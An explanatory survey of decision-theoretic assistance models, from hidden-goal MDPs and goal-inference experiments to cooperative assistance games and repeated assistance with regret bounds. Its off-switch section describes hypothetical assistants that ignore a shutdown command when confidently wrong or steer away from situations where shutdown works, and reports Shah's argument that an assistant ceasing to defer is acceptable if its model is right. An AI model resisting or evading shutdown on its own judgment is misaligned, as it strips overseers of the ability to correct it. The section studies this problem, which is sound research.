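1. Suppose the assistant offers help with action a, and the human refuses and does b instead.
2. The refusal removes every goal for which a was acceptable, since a human with such a goal would have said yes. Doing b removes every goal for which b is not acceptable.
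3. If the goals that favour a held at least half of the probability left on the list, the refusal alone removes at least half.
4. If they held less than half, the goals that favour b also held less than half, because the assistant chose the offer with the largest total. Only goals that favour b can survive, so more than half of the probability goes.
5. Each refusal therefore at least halves the probability on the list. It starts at 1, so after n refusals at most 1/2ⁿ remains.
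6. The true goal always stays on the list, so p(g) is at most 1/2ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/p(g)).
7. Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely goals, the human refuses at most three offers, because 1/8 is 1/2³. With four goals whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the human refuses at most one, two, three and three offers, respectively. The average maximum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3, or 1.75.

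The bound doesn't depend on how big the building is, how long the episode lasts or how random the environment is. Fern and Tadepalli consider it natural because a human who communicated the goal directly would need to send as much information.

If the assistant has the wrong prior, using q(g) when the true probabilities are p(g), the limit for each goal becomes log₂(1/q(g)). The bound on the average rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p(g) × log₂(p(g)/q(g)), which is zero when q and p are the same. If the assistant wrongly treats the four goals above as equally likely, the limit is two refusals for every goal. The bound on the average then rises from 1.75 to 2, but the worst case falls from three refusals to two.

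An assistant that knows nothing about the person's habits can therefore treat all goals as equally likely, which guarantees at most log₂|G| refusals, where |G| is the number of goals. For a thousand goals, the maximum is nine. Misplaced confidence can lead to more refusals. If the assistant gives the true goal a probability of 1/1,024, the person may have to refuse ten offers, and if it gives that goal a probability of zero, the number of refusals is no longer guaranteed to stay within any limit.

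In some buildings no assistant can do much better. Suppose eight equally likely rooms lie at the ends of three successive forks. At each fork the human is equally likely to go either way, so whatever the assistant offers, they have a one-half chance of refusing it, and they refuse 1.5 offers on average over the three forks. More generally, in some problems every assistant has an expected regret of at least log₂|G|/2. This is half the upper bound for equally likely goals, and Fern and colleagues left open whether the gap between the two bounds can be closed.

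### Predictable people

The myopic assistant is exactly optimal, on average, if the human has only one acceptable action for each state and goal. The human then does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant learns the same thing from any offer and gains nothing by planning ahead.

If the environment is also deterministic, a computer can find, in polynomial time, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It builds a tree of the routes from the starting point to every goal, then ranks each point, working back from the endpoints to the start. An endpoint has rank 0. A junction takes the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two or more branches tie for highest. The rank at the start is the largest number of refusals possible under the best policy.

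The eight rooms behind three forks give a tree of rank 3. If the eight rooms are instead along a single corridor, seven behind side doors and one at the far end, the tree has rank 1, because the assistant can keep offering to open the way ahead and the human refuses at most once, when they turn into a side room. If all rooms are equally likely, the entropy bound is 3 for both buildings, so the bound can be far from tight.

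People often have several equally good routes to their goal. If the number of acceptable actions never exceeds a constant k and the environment is deterministic, minimising the worst-case regret is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the regret bound limits a good plan to at most log₂|G| refusals. A human with a given goal can branch off in different directions only after refusing an offer, so the whole plan is short enough to check in polynomial time.

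Fern and Tadepalli give an example on a grid of rooms where k is 2. From one corner, the best plan leads to at most one refusal, while a plan that first offers the door on the right can lead to two.

### From the theorem to a working assistant

Many assistants can do harm. For example, if a kitchen helper fetches the wrong ingredient, the cook may have to put it back. Fern and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general, so they used a heuristic that is also largely myopic.

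After each human action, the assistant uses Bayes' rule and the policy π to update P(g), its probability for each goal g. It then scores each of its own possible actions in the present state s by

H(a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(s, a),

where the sum runs over the goals and Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, if the assistant knew the goal to be g. It takes the action with the highest score. This expected-Q rule also goes by the name QMDP.

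In the two-gate corridor, before the person has moved, opening either gate scores 5 and waiting scores 9, because an assistant that knew the goal would open the right gate one round later. The assistant correctly waits. After the person takes one step to the right, opening the right-hand gate and waiting both score 9, although waiting is worth only about 8.5. The rule overrates waiting because it scores each action as if all doubt about the goal would vanish after the current move. For the same reason, it gives no credit for gaining information. If the assistant could spend the round asking a question, that would also score 9, the same as waiting.

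Fern and colleagues argue that this matters little when people's ordinary actions soon reveal their goals. When actions don't reveal the goal soon enough, the assistant can search a few moves ahead, simulating possible human replies and the resulting beliefs, and apply the rule only at the end of the search. The computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

Later work still uses the expected-Q rule. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with drawing one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and helping with that goal. Expected-Q was safer when the quickest way to one goal would have put another likely goal out of reach. But in one problem where the assistant inferred the wrong goal, expected-Q failed and the random method sometimes helped.

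All of this requires π, the human's policy, which a new assistant doesn't know. Learning it only by counting what the person does in every state with every goal would take far too long. Fern and colleagues therefore start by assuming that the human is Boltzmann-rational, with the value of each action computed for a world without an assistant. They treat this initial guess as a number of imaginary past observations and add the real ones to it. For example, suppose the guess is worth ten observations and gives the left-hand route an 80% chance and the right-hand route 20%. If the person then takes the right-hand route ten times, the estimate for that route becomes (2 + 10)/20, or 60%. This makes the assistant useful from the first day, while it gradually learns the person's habits.

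Two shortcuts reduce the computing time. One never updates the initial Boltzmann guess. The other, called policy rollout, estimates Q_g by simulating one assistant action and then letting the human finish alone.

### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues first tested the method in the mid-2000s, on problems that are tiny by current standards. The results are now mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a general model of assistance could help real people.

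In the doorman game, the player moved around a seven-by-seven grid with a door on each side of every cell. The computer showed the player what to fetch, such as wood, food or gold, but the assistant had no access to this goal. After each of the player's moves, the assistant could open one door, which closed a step later. The subjects were 12 computer science graduate students at Oregon State University, the researchers' own university.

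With policy rollout, the players used 339 actions in total, where perfect players without help would have needed 750, and the average saving per trial was 55%. With the fixed Boltzmann guess, they used 435 actions instead of 882, an average saving of 51%. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The player always had to open the first door, so even an assistant that knew the goal could not save every action. Excluding that first action, the real assistant saved 65%.

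The researchers calculated the unaided totals rather than measuring them. Real players would probably have wandered a little, so the true savings may have been larger. Some players took the same route whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. Savings stayed near 50% even when players chose poor routes, and players said in a survey afterwards that they liked this tolerance.

To test whether looking further ahead would help, the researchers replaced the students with simulated players trained on the students' recorded moves.

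| Search before each assistant action | Average saving | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy rollout only) | 54.3% | 0.03 |
| Depth 2, one sample | 58.8% | 0.10 |
| Depth 2, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 |
| Depth 3, one sample | 60.0% | 0.38 |
| Depth 3, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 |

The deepest search saved eight percentage points more but took over 80 times as long. The gain may be smaller with real people, because the search used the exact policy that generated the simulated players' moves and would have only an estimate of a real person's policy.

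The kitchen game had eight recipes, six ingredients on two shelves and about 140,000 states. The assistant could take several actions in a row, such as opening a shelf or fetching an ingredient, but it could not pour anything into the bowl, because pouring was irreversible. The cook could not ignore the assistant's actions, so the theorems for helper actions don't cover this game. With both shortcuts, 12 subjects needed 1,175 actions instead of 3,188, an average reduction of 64%. With the fixed guess but no rollout, the reduction was 54%, because the assistant waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest. In simulations, deeper search made no significant difference.

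The third test used records of real work. An existing program suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file, and took the user straight to the first. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 such requests over 226 folders with a simulated user, who needed an average of 1.37 clicks per request with the existing program and about 2.6 with Windows' default. Making new suggestions after each click lowered the average to 1.34, and considering every folder, including ones the user had never opened, lowered it to 1.32. Doing both lowered it to 1.23, about 10% below the existing program.

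A companion paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance: Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006), traces an early version of the gain to eliminating requests that took more than six clicks. These disappeared because the assistant could recover from a bad first guess. But it picked the right folder on the first try less often than the existing program, which chose from a shorter list.

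### Goals that are missing from the list

The assistant needs a list of possible goals before it starts. Fern and colleagues saw no clear way for the assistant to learn this list, since it can observe actions but not goals. They expected designers to write an incomplete but useful list. When the goals are folders, a computer can list them all, but nobody can list everything a person might want to do in a kitchen. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), research on goal prediction has mostly used fixed lists.

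Language models have made open lists of goals practical. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) builds its list from conversation, adding goals as the user talks and deleting those that no longer seem relevant. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses an open list, for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model repeatedly proposes goals that make sense in the scene, such as opening the oven, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to judge how likely each one is from the person's movements. The robot never gives a goal a probability above 95%, and it returns full control to the person if the movements fit none of the goals.

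In Fu and colleagues' study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to steering alone and to two other assistants. With it, participants finished tasks about as quickly and as often as when steering alone, but spent less of that time using the joystick.

Tracking several possible goals still helps when a language model infers them. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to propose goals that would make a person's observed actions likely. In a simulated household, the assistant sped up tasks by 19.1% when it tracked several possible goals and by 10.3% when it tracked only the most likely one. In a simpler grid game, the much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the assistant kept changing direction. When 12 human participants took part in the household simulation, the trained assistant sped up tasks by 19.7%,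 compared with 2.6% for the same model without the training.

### People who change their minds

An assistant that assumes the goal never changes is slow to detect a change. In the corridor, where people step the wrong way one time in ten, someone who has taken ten steps to the right and then changes their mind must take ten steps to the left before the assistant's belief returns to even odds. The simple assistant with the entropy guarantee does worse, because it never reconsiders a goal it has ruled out.

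*NOPA* (2023), a system for helping in a simulated home, instead gives the goal its own transition probabilities, so the goal can change from one step to the next. If the corridor assistant assumed a 5% chance that the person changes their mind before each step, two steps to the left would raise the probability of the left-hand exit to about 84%, no matter how long the person had been walking right. However, the assistant could then never be quite as sure of the goal of a person who is not going to change their mind.

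### A human who takes no notice

Fern and colleagues model a human who is unaware of the assistant's presence and beliefs. In the helper-action model, this person accepts a useful offer of help when one appears but never plans for one. A real resident who comes to rely on an assistant to open doors may stop in front of one and wait. The pause would mislead an assistant that has learned how the resident behaves alone about the resident's goal. The assistant in the experiments could relearn the person's policy after each episode, but this helps only if the person's behavior changes slowly.

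The assumption that people always accept useful help can also fail. If the resident is distracted and refuses one good offer, the simple assistant removes their true goal from its list, and the halving argument no longer holds. The Bayesian version can recover because it models the human as Boltzmann-rational, which gives every action some probability, so no goal's probability reaches zero. Describing people who reject good advice because they misjudge the situation requires a different model.

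An oblivious human also never tries to make the goal clear. Given two equally short routes, for example, they don't favor the one that reveals more about the goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) lists Fern and colleagues' model among the origins of assistance games, in which the human can take into account what the assistant will learn from their actions.

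## Assistance games, in which the human knows the assistant is learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistance games, which treat the human as a second player instead of part of the environment. The human might show a new helper where the spare key hangs, or exaggerate their first step towards the gate they want, so that the helper learns sooner.

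### Two players and one reward

An assistance game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player and a rule for how both players' actions change the state. It also has a reward parameter, θ, which stands for what the human wants. Before play begins, θ is drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, and only the human sees its value. In each round, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ).

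The parameter θ never changes, so the human's preferences are fixed, but the human and the assistant still influence each other. The human's actions change the shared world and the assistant's belief about θ, and that belief affects what the assistant does next.

A solution is a pair of policies. The human's policy can depend on θ and the history so far, while the assistant's can depend only on the history. The optimal pair earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. This is the best the two could do if they agreed on a complete plan before the human learned θ. A person and a household robot never agree on such a plan in advance, so the optimal pair is better read as an upper limit on their performance than as a prediction of it.

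The human has an incentive to teach, and the assistant to learn, because both get more reward when the assistant is better informed. The reward function has no separate term for teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that "cooperative" in the game's original name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, refers to this incentive. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an older method that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they act like an expert working alone. If IRL is used naively, a robot that watches someone's morning routine may also learn to seek coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot shares the human's reward, so it makes the coffee for the human.

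### Why a good demonstration can be bad work

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game about office supplies. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. For someone working alone, two staples are the best choice, worth 1.02 against 1 for one of each. But an assistant that treats the two staples as an expert's demonstration learns only that θ is below 0.5. It plans for the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this human. If the human had made one of each, the assistant would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have got 0.02 less in the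 first round but 4.1 more in the second.

Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Over all values of θ, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because most values fall outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55.

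*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking game in which teaching matters more. The human is equally likely to want a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. They earn 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. The assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need.

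A human who ignores the assistant picks at random among the ingredients of their dish. If they pick bread, the probability that they want a sandwich rises only to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. Picking a tomato would reveal which dish they want, but this happens in only one in six games.

In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares a tomato, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here it causes no delay, because the assistant has already prepared the meat and the two can add both pieces of bread in the next round. The assistant can infer from the pause that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have prepared a tomato.

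In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the human ignored the assistant, the pair failed up to half the time. In another test, with four recipes, simulated humans who taught got the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when they made Boltzmann-style errors. Those who ignored the assistant got it about 70% of the time if they were otherwise rational and about 40% if they were not. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

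Teaching can help even if the assistant isn't expecting it. In an experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a simulated human moved across a grid while the assistant watched and applied ordinary IRL, and then the assistant took over from a random position. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding square and stayed there, while an instructive one also passed through other rewarding areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the assistant had less regret after the instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the assistant expected the human to be only moderately reliable, because many reward functions share the same best route and an assistant that expects perfection can't tell them apart.

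### Solving the game with one decision-maker

A game between two players who share a reward but have private information is a Dec-POMDP, and solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete in general. But in an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees whatever both players see but doesn't know θ. The coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule covering every possible θ, such as "prepare a tomato if you want soup, and do nothing if you want a sandwich". The human's action then reveals something about θ. The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a partly hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP, and its best policy gives the best pair of policies for the original game. The assistant therefore doesn't need to remember the whole history, only the current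 state and its belief about θ.

The drawback is the number of rules the coordinator must consider. If the human has |A_H| actions and there are |Θ| possible goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator must consider each one with each of the assistant's actions. In a kitchen with three ingredients, each player has four actions, including doing nothing. Two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 combinations, and six give 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384.

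Malik and colleagues found that the coordinator can skip nearly all of them. Exact POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last round. When such an algorithm reaches an earlier round, it already has the assistant's plans for later rounds, including a response to each thing the human might do. The human knows θ, so the algorithm can calculate what each human action is worth to them:

Q_H(s, aH, σ) = Σ T(s, aH, aR, s′) × α(s′).

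Here s is the state together with θ, σ is a plan that starts with the assistant's action aR, T is the probability of moving to s′, and α(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ with the response the plan prescribes after aH. The sum runs over possible next states. The modified Bellman update, the step that computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations, is then

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max Q_H(s, aH, σ),

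where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the human's actions. The algorithm works out the human's best reply for each θ separately, and this makes it unnecessary to try every rule. The only actions left to search over are the assistant's own, of which there are four in the kitchen however many recipes it has. The result is still optimal, because a rational human would have chosen the best reply anyway.

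With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the modified one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, and the standard one had not finished after two hours.

The shortcut assumes that the human knows the full state, the goal and how the assistant will respond to each action, so it fails if the assistant can see parts of the world that the human can't. It still works for an imperfect human if the maximum is replaced with a known formula that turns the values Q_H into probabilities, such as Boltzmann's.

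The remaining problem is still a POMDP, so large games, such as one played in Minecraft, need approximate methods. The calculation also chooses both players' policies at once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove bounds on regret for a pair who must instead learn to work together over repeated rounds.

### Learning while helping

A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by having the assistant learn the human's reward function in one phase and optimise it in the next. The office-supplies game works this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the second phase of any such game, the assistant should act as if the average θ were the true one. It may still be uncertain about θ, but this no longer affects what it does, since it will receive no more evidence.

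An assistant with a single policy for learning and acting could still follow the two-phase schedule, so the best single policy is never worse than the best two-phase one. It is often better, because some work is useful whatever the goal turns out to be. In the cooking game, the assistant prepares meat before it knows the recipe. Soup takes four units, so two cooks who both start immediately can finish in two rounds. They would need three if the assistant only watched during the first round.

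A single policy can also delay a question until the answer matters. Suppose the helper in the corridor can ask which exit a person wants, but loses two points for asking. Four times in five, building work has closed one of the exits by the time they arrive. A helper that must learn the preference first loses two points every time, while one that waits asks only if both exits are usable and loses 0.4 points on average.

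The assistant's abilities also determine what it tries to learn. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gives the example of an assistant that can only design computer chips. It has a reason to learn which features of a chip the person cares about, but not the rest of their values, and nobody has to program in this narrow focus.

*AssistanceZero* makes a related criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. Training that rewards each answer separately discourages the chatbot from asking clarifying questions, because a question may improve only later answers.

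### A message in one block

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which an assistant can learn and act well without planning that takes a lot of computation. In its example, a building task, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the assistant will each add one more. The possible goals are a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

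Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that the human wants the wide shape, and models the human as an expert who ignores the assistant. Someone who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can correctly place it in either position, so the assistant gives each position a probability of one half. If the human places a block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the assistant puts its own block on top.

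If the human had started on top, the assistant would have been certain of the tall shape and placed its block at the side. It would have built the tall shape whatever the human did. The paper calls such an assistant incorrigible because the human cannot correct it within the round.

If the assistant starts with probability b that the human wants the wide shape, its belief in that shape cannot rise above 2b/(1 + b) after one block, which is below one half whenever b is less than one third. Assuming a more rational human doesn't raise this limit, because a perfectly rational human who wants the tall shape would still be indifferent between the two positions. The same kind of limit applies whenever an action is optimal for more than one goal.

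The remedy is to reason one step further and model a human who knows that the assistant interprets blocks this way and chooses its reply with Boltzmann noise. When b is 0.2 and the assistant's reliability β is 1, the two positions have these expected values.

| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The human who wants the tall shape now prefers to place a block on top, because this makes the assistant certain of the goal. The assistant then replies correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 66% after a block at the side. A rational human would now choose the side only for the wide shape and the top only for the tall one, so an assistant that expects such teaching can identify the goal from a single block. Researchers call the human's behavior pedagogic and the assistant's interpretation pragmatic,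 like that of a listener who considers why a speaker chose one phrase over another.

The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if the game is action-separable. This requires that each goal have its own set of best signals, with no signal shared between goals, and that after any of these signals the human and the assistant can still get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The policies are optimal because they do as well as the best pair would if both players knew the goal, and no pair can do better than that.

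An algorithm checks whether a game qualifies and, if so, finds the signals, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. It first needs the values for the easier problem in which both players know the goal. The blocks game qualifies, but the office-supplies game does not, because its human has three actions and infinitely many possible values of θ, and gives up a little reward to signal.

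The experiments, which had no human participants, applied the algorithm to the two-shape example with many starting beliefs and levels of human reliability. As the human became more reliable, the ordinary assistant's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic assistant's approached certainty.

The guarantee applies to a human of unlimited reliability. In practice, the reliability the assistant needs depends heavily on its initial beliefs. By the paper's formulas, if the starting probability of the wide shape is 0.2, a human with a β just under 3 can convince the pragmatic assistant with one block. If the starting probability is 0.01, β has to be about 270. In that case, a human who wants the tall shape gains less than 0.02 points by choosing the top over the side, and only someone almost inhumanly consistent would act on so small a difference.

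The method also depends on people teaching. In the example with b at 0.2, the ordinary assistant always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. If everyone teaches perfectly, the pragmatic assistant is always right. If no one teaches, half of those who want the tall shape place their block at the side, and the pragmatic assistant misreads them, so it is right only 60% of the time. It is right more often than the ordinary assistant only if more than half of people teach.

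The paper acknowledges that earlier researchers had raised this worry, and answers that a pragmatic assistant at least gives people more control over the outcome. That is true in the example, but a person who doesn't know they have this control can end up worse off because of it. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes the same tension more generally, saying that an elaborate code can carry far more information about someone's goals than imitation can, but if the two sides use different codes, there is no limit to how badly the assistant may do. The blocks code is less arbitrary than most, since it comes from how a person would build alone.

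### Letting the human switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-round assistance game to study whether an assistant has a reason to let itself be switched off. The assistant is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

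Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average if the human knows U and stops the action only when it is harmful. So the assistant should wait, even though the action is probably good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U, so the assistant would have no reason to leave a switch working if lightning, rather than the human, might trip it.

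Human error weakens the incentive to wait. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting in the example is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting only if e is below about 36%. A more confident assistant that put the chance of harm at 1% would wait only if the human erred less than about 5% of the time. An assistant with no doubt would defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

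Designers can't fix this by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but eventually made the assistant less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The model also treats the human's decision as the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the assistant might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

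### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

The assistant has reason to defer because the human knows something it doesn't. This reason weakens as the assistant learns, until it gains no new information from the human's order to stop. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. They object that the assistant in this model ignores the off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when the switch should work best.

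Filan put the objection to Hadfield-Menell, who replied that if the assistant had learned the person's preferences correctly, nobody would need the switch. He added that preferences may drift, and that it is probably a mistake to build systems that end up as perfectly rational optimisers. He and Smitha Milli studied a repeated version of the game in which the human recommends one of ten actions each round. An assistant that weighed the recommendation against its own estimate did better than one that always obeyed, as long as its model included every feature the human cared about. When the model lacked important features, the assistant could disobey in the first round and end up confidently wrong.

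*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm such an error can do. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of games, a programming error makes the assistant believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, so it always chooses that action, whatever the human says. In 5% of games, the assistant has this error and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5. Since the human can gain at most 2 in any other game, they lose on average whatever they do.

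A shutdown command doesn't help if the assistant can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty assistant overrules it. If the designers program the assistant to obey the command unconditionally, the human can earn 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the assistant can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the system, rather than on the whole model of human values being right.

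Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks an assistant that stops deferring is acceptable if its model is right, just as loving parents don't obey a toddler who wishes them dead in a tantrum. He argues that people distrust machines that pursue a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, whereas an ideal assistant would take great care to get it right. For example, an assistant with a billion years ahead of it could spend a thousand of them learning one more fact about what people want, as long as that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

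Shah concedes that the assistant needs a correct model of how human behaviour reflects human wishes, and that nobody knows how to build one. A slightly wrong model could lead to a badly wrong goal. He is not sure that it would, since there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered, for instance.

This disagreement is partly about what the formalism is for. Carey tests it as a design and finds it unsafe without a separate shutdown mechanism. Shah sees an assistance game as a mathematical statement of what people want from an assistant, not a method for building one. Hadfield-Menell likewise told Filan that the games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that building existing systems as solutions to them would do little by itself to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

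Deep learning makes it hard to find a method that achieves the goal. Developers search for a decision-making program that performs well in training instead of writing one themselves, and a program can perform well in training without keeping track of any uncertainty about what people want.

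## Repeated assistance with learning guarantees

A human and an assistant who have agreed on nothing in advance must find good policies by trial and error, each adjusting to the other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, give the first algorithms that provably do this in a reasonable amount of computing time. The algorithms guarantee about 63% of the best possible reward, and the human has to do most of the difficult calculation.

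### One exchange per round

Before play begins, nature fixes a preference θ for each of T rounds. Each round then has three steps:

1. The human sees θ and acts.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on θ and on both actions.

A human policy gives an action for every preference θ, and an assistant policy gives a response to every human action. Unlike in the original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ can change each round, and no physical state carries over.

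Suppose a person wants tea, muesli or porridge each morning. They fetch a mug or a bowl, and the assistant then brings hot water or milk.

| Person fetches | Assistant brings | Reward if they want tea | Muesli | Porridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Hot water | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mug | Milk | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bowl | Hot water | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Bowl | Milk | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If each preference comes up on one of three mornings, the best plan is for the assistant to bring hot water when the person fetches a mug and milk when the person fetches a bowl. This earns 1 + 1 + 0.6, or 2.6 points. A person who wants porridge should then fetch a mug, even though porridge is better in a bowl, because the assistant would respond to a bowl by bringing milk.

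The person and the assistant could also settle into a worse habit, in which the assistant brings milk when the person fetches a mug and hot water when the person fetches a bowl. The person then fetches a mug only for muesli, and together they earn 2.3. Neither can improve on this alone. If the assistant began to bring hot water for mugs, it would spoil the muesli, and the person can't do better given how the assistant currently responds.

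Simple learners can get stuck without reaching the best convention. In a signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal with no prior meaning, and a receiver has to choose the act that matches the state. *How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2021) reports that simulated players who just repeat what has worked fail to reach the best convention in about 9% of runs with three states, three signals and three acts, and in about 59% of runs with eight of each.

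The assistant also learns less from each round than the human does. It observes the reward for its own response, but it can't work out what another response would have earned because it never observes θ. The human knows θ and can work out the reward for every pair of actions.

### Regret against a discounted benchmark

The α-approximate assistance regret is

α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies would have earned over the T rounds) − (what the two actually earned).

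The benchmark pair is chosen with hindsight, but its assistant still sees only the human's actions. In the breakfast example, the benchmark is therefore 2.6 points, whereas an assistant that saw θ could earn 3. A pair that earns 2 points has a regret of 0.6 if α is 1. If α is 0.63, the target drops to about 1.64 and the regret is negative.

Finding the benchmark pair by brute force is feasible only in tiny games. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. Ten preferences and five actions on each side give 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion pairs.

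Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first remove the need to search over human policies. Once the assistant has a fixed response to each human action, the best human policy is easy to find by choosing, for each preference, the action–response pair with the highest reward. That leaves 5⁵, or 3,125, assistant policies to search. This number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, and with 20 actions on each side it is about 10²⁶.

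The next step is to treat an assistant policy as a list of pairs, such as "mug, hot water" and "bowl, milk", with at most one response for each human action. The value of a list S for preference θ is

V_θ(S) = the highest reward r(a_H, a_A; θ) among the pairs (a_H, a_A) in S.

This function is submodular. For someone who wants porridge, adding "mug, hot water" to an empty list raises the value from 0 to 0.6. If the list already contains "bowl, milk", the same addition raises the value only from 0.5 to 0.6. As with the menus of promises, only the best option counts, so a pair never adds more value after the list has grown than it would have before. The total over all the rounds is also submodular.

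### Where the 63% comes from

A greedy method would start with the pair with the highest total over the three mornings, which is "bowl, hot water" with 1.7 points. This choice rules out milk for the bowl. The best remaining addition is "mug, milk", so the method ends up with the inferior habit worth 2.3 points.

*Online Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint with Application to Learning Assignments* (Golovin, Krause and Streeter, 2014) studies a problem of the same form, in which a website assigns one advertisement to each position on a page. Filling the positions greedily, one after another, guarantees only half the optimum, and in one of the paper's examples it earns barely half.

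To do better, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm by Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. An imaginary planner, who chooses both policies and learns each θ after the round, begins with a fractional plan. The plan gives every pair a weight, for example half hot water and half milk for each container. For a given θ, the planner sorts the pairs by reward, from r₁ down to the smallest, and scores the plan by

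Σ (r_k − r_(k+1)) × min(1, y₁ + … + y_k),

where y_k is the weight on the kth pair and the reward after the last one counts as zero. This score is concave in the weights, so standard methods can improve the plan a little after each round without searching through whole policies. The planner then rounds the plan, drawing one definite response for each human action with the weights as probabilities.

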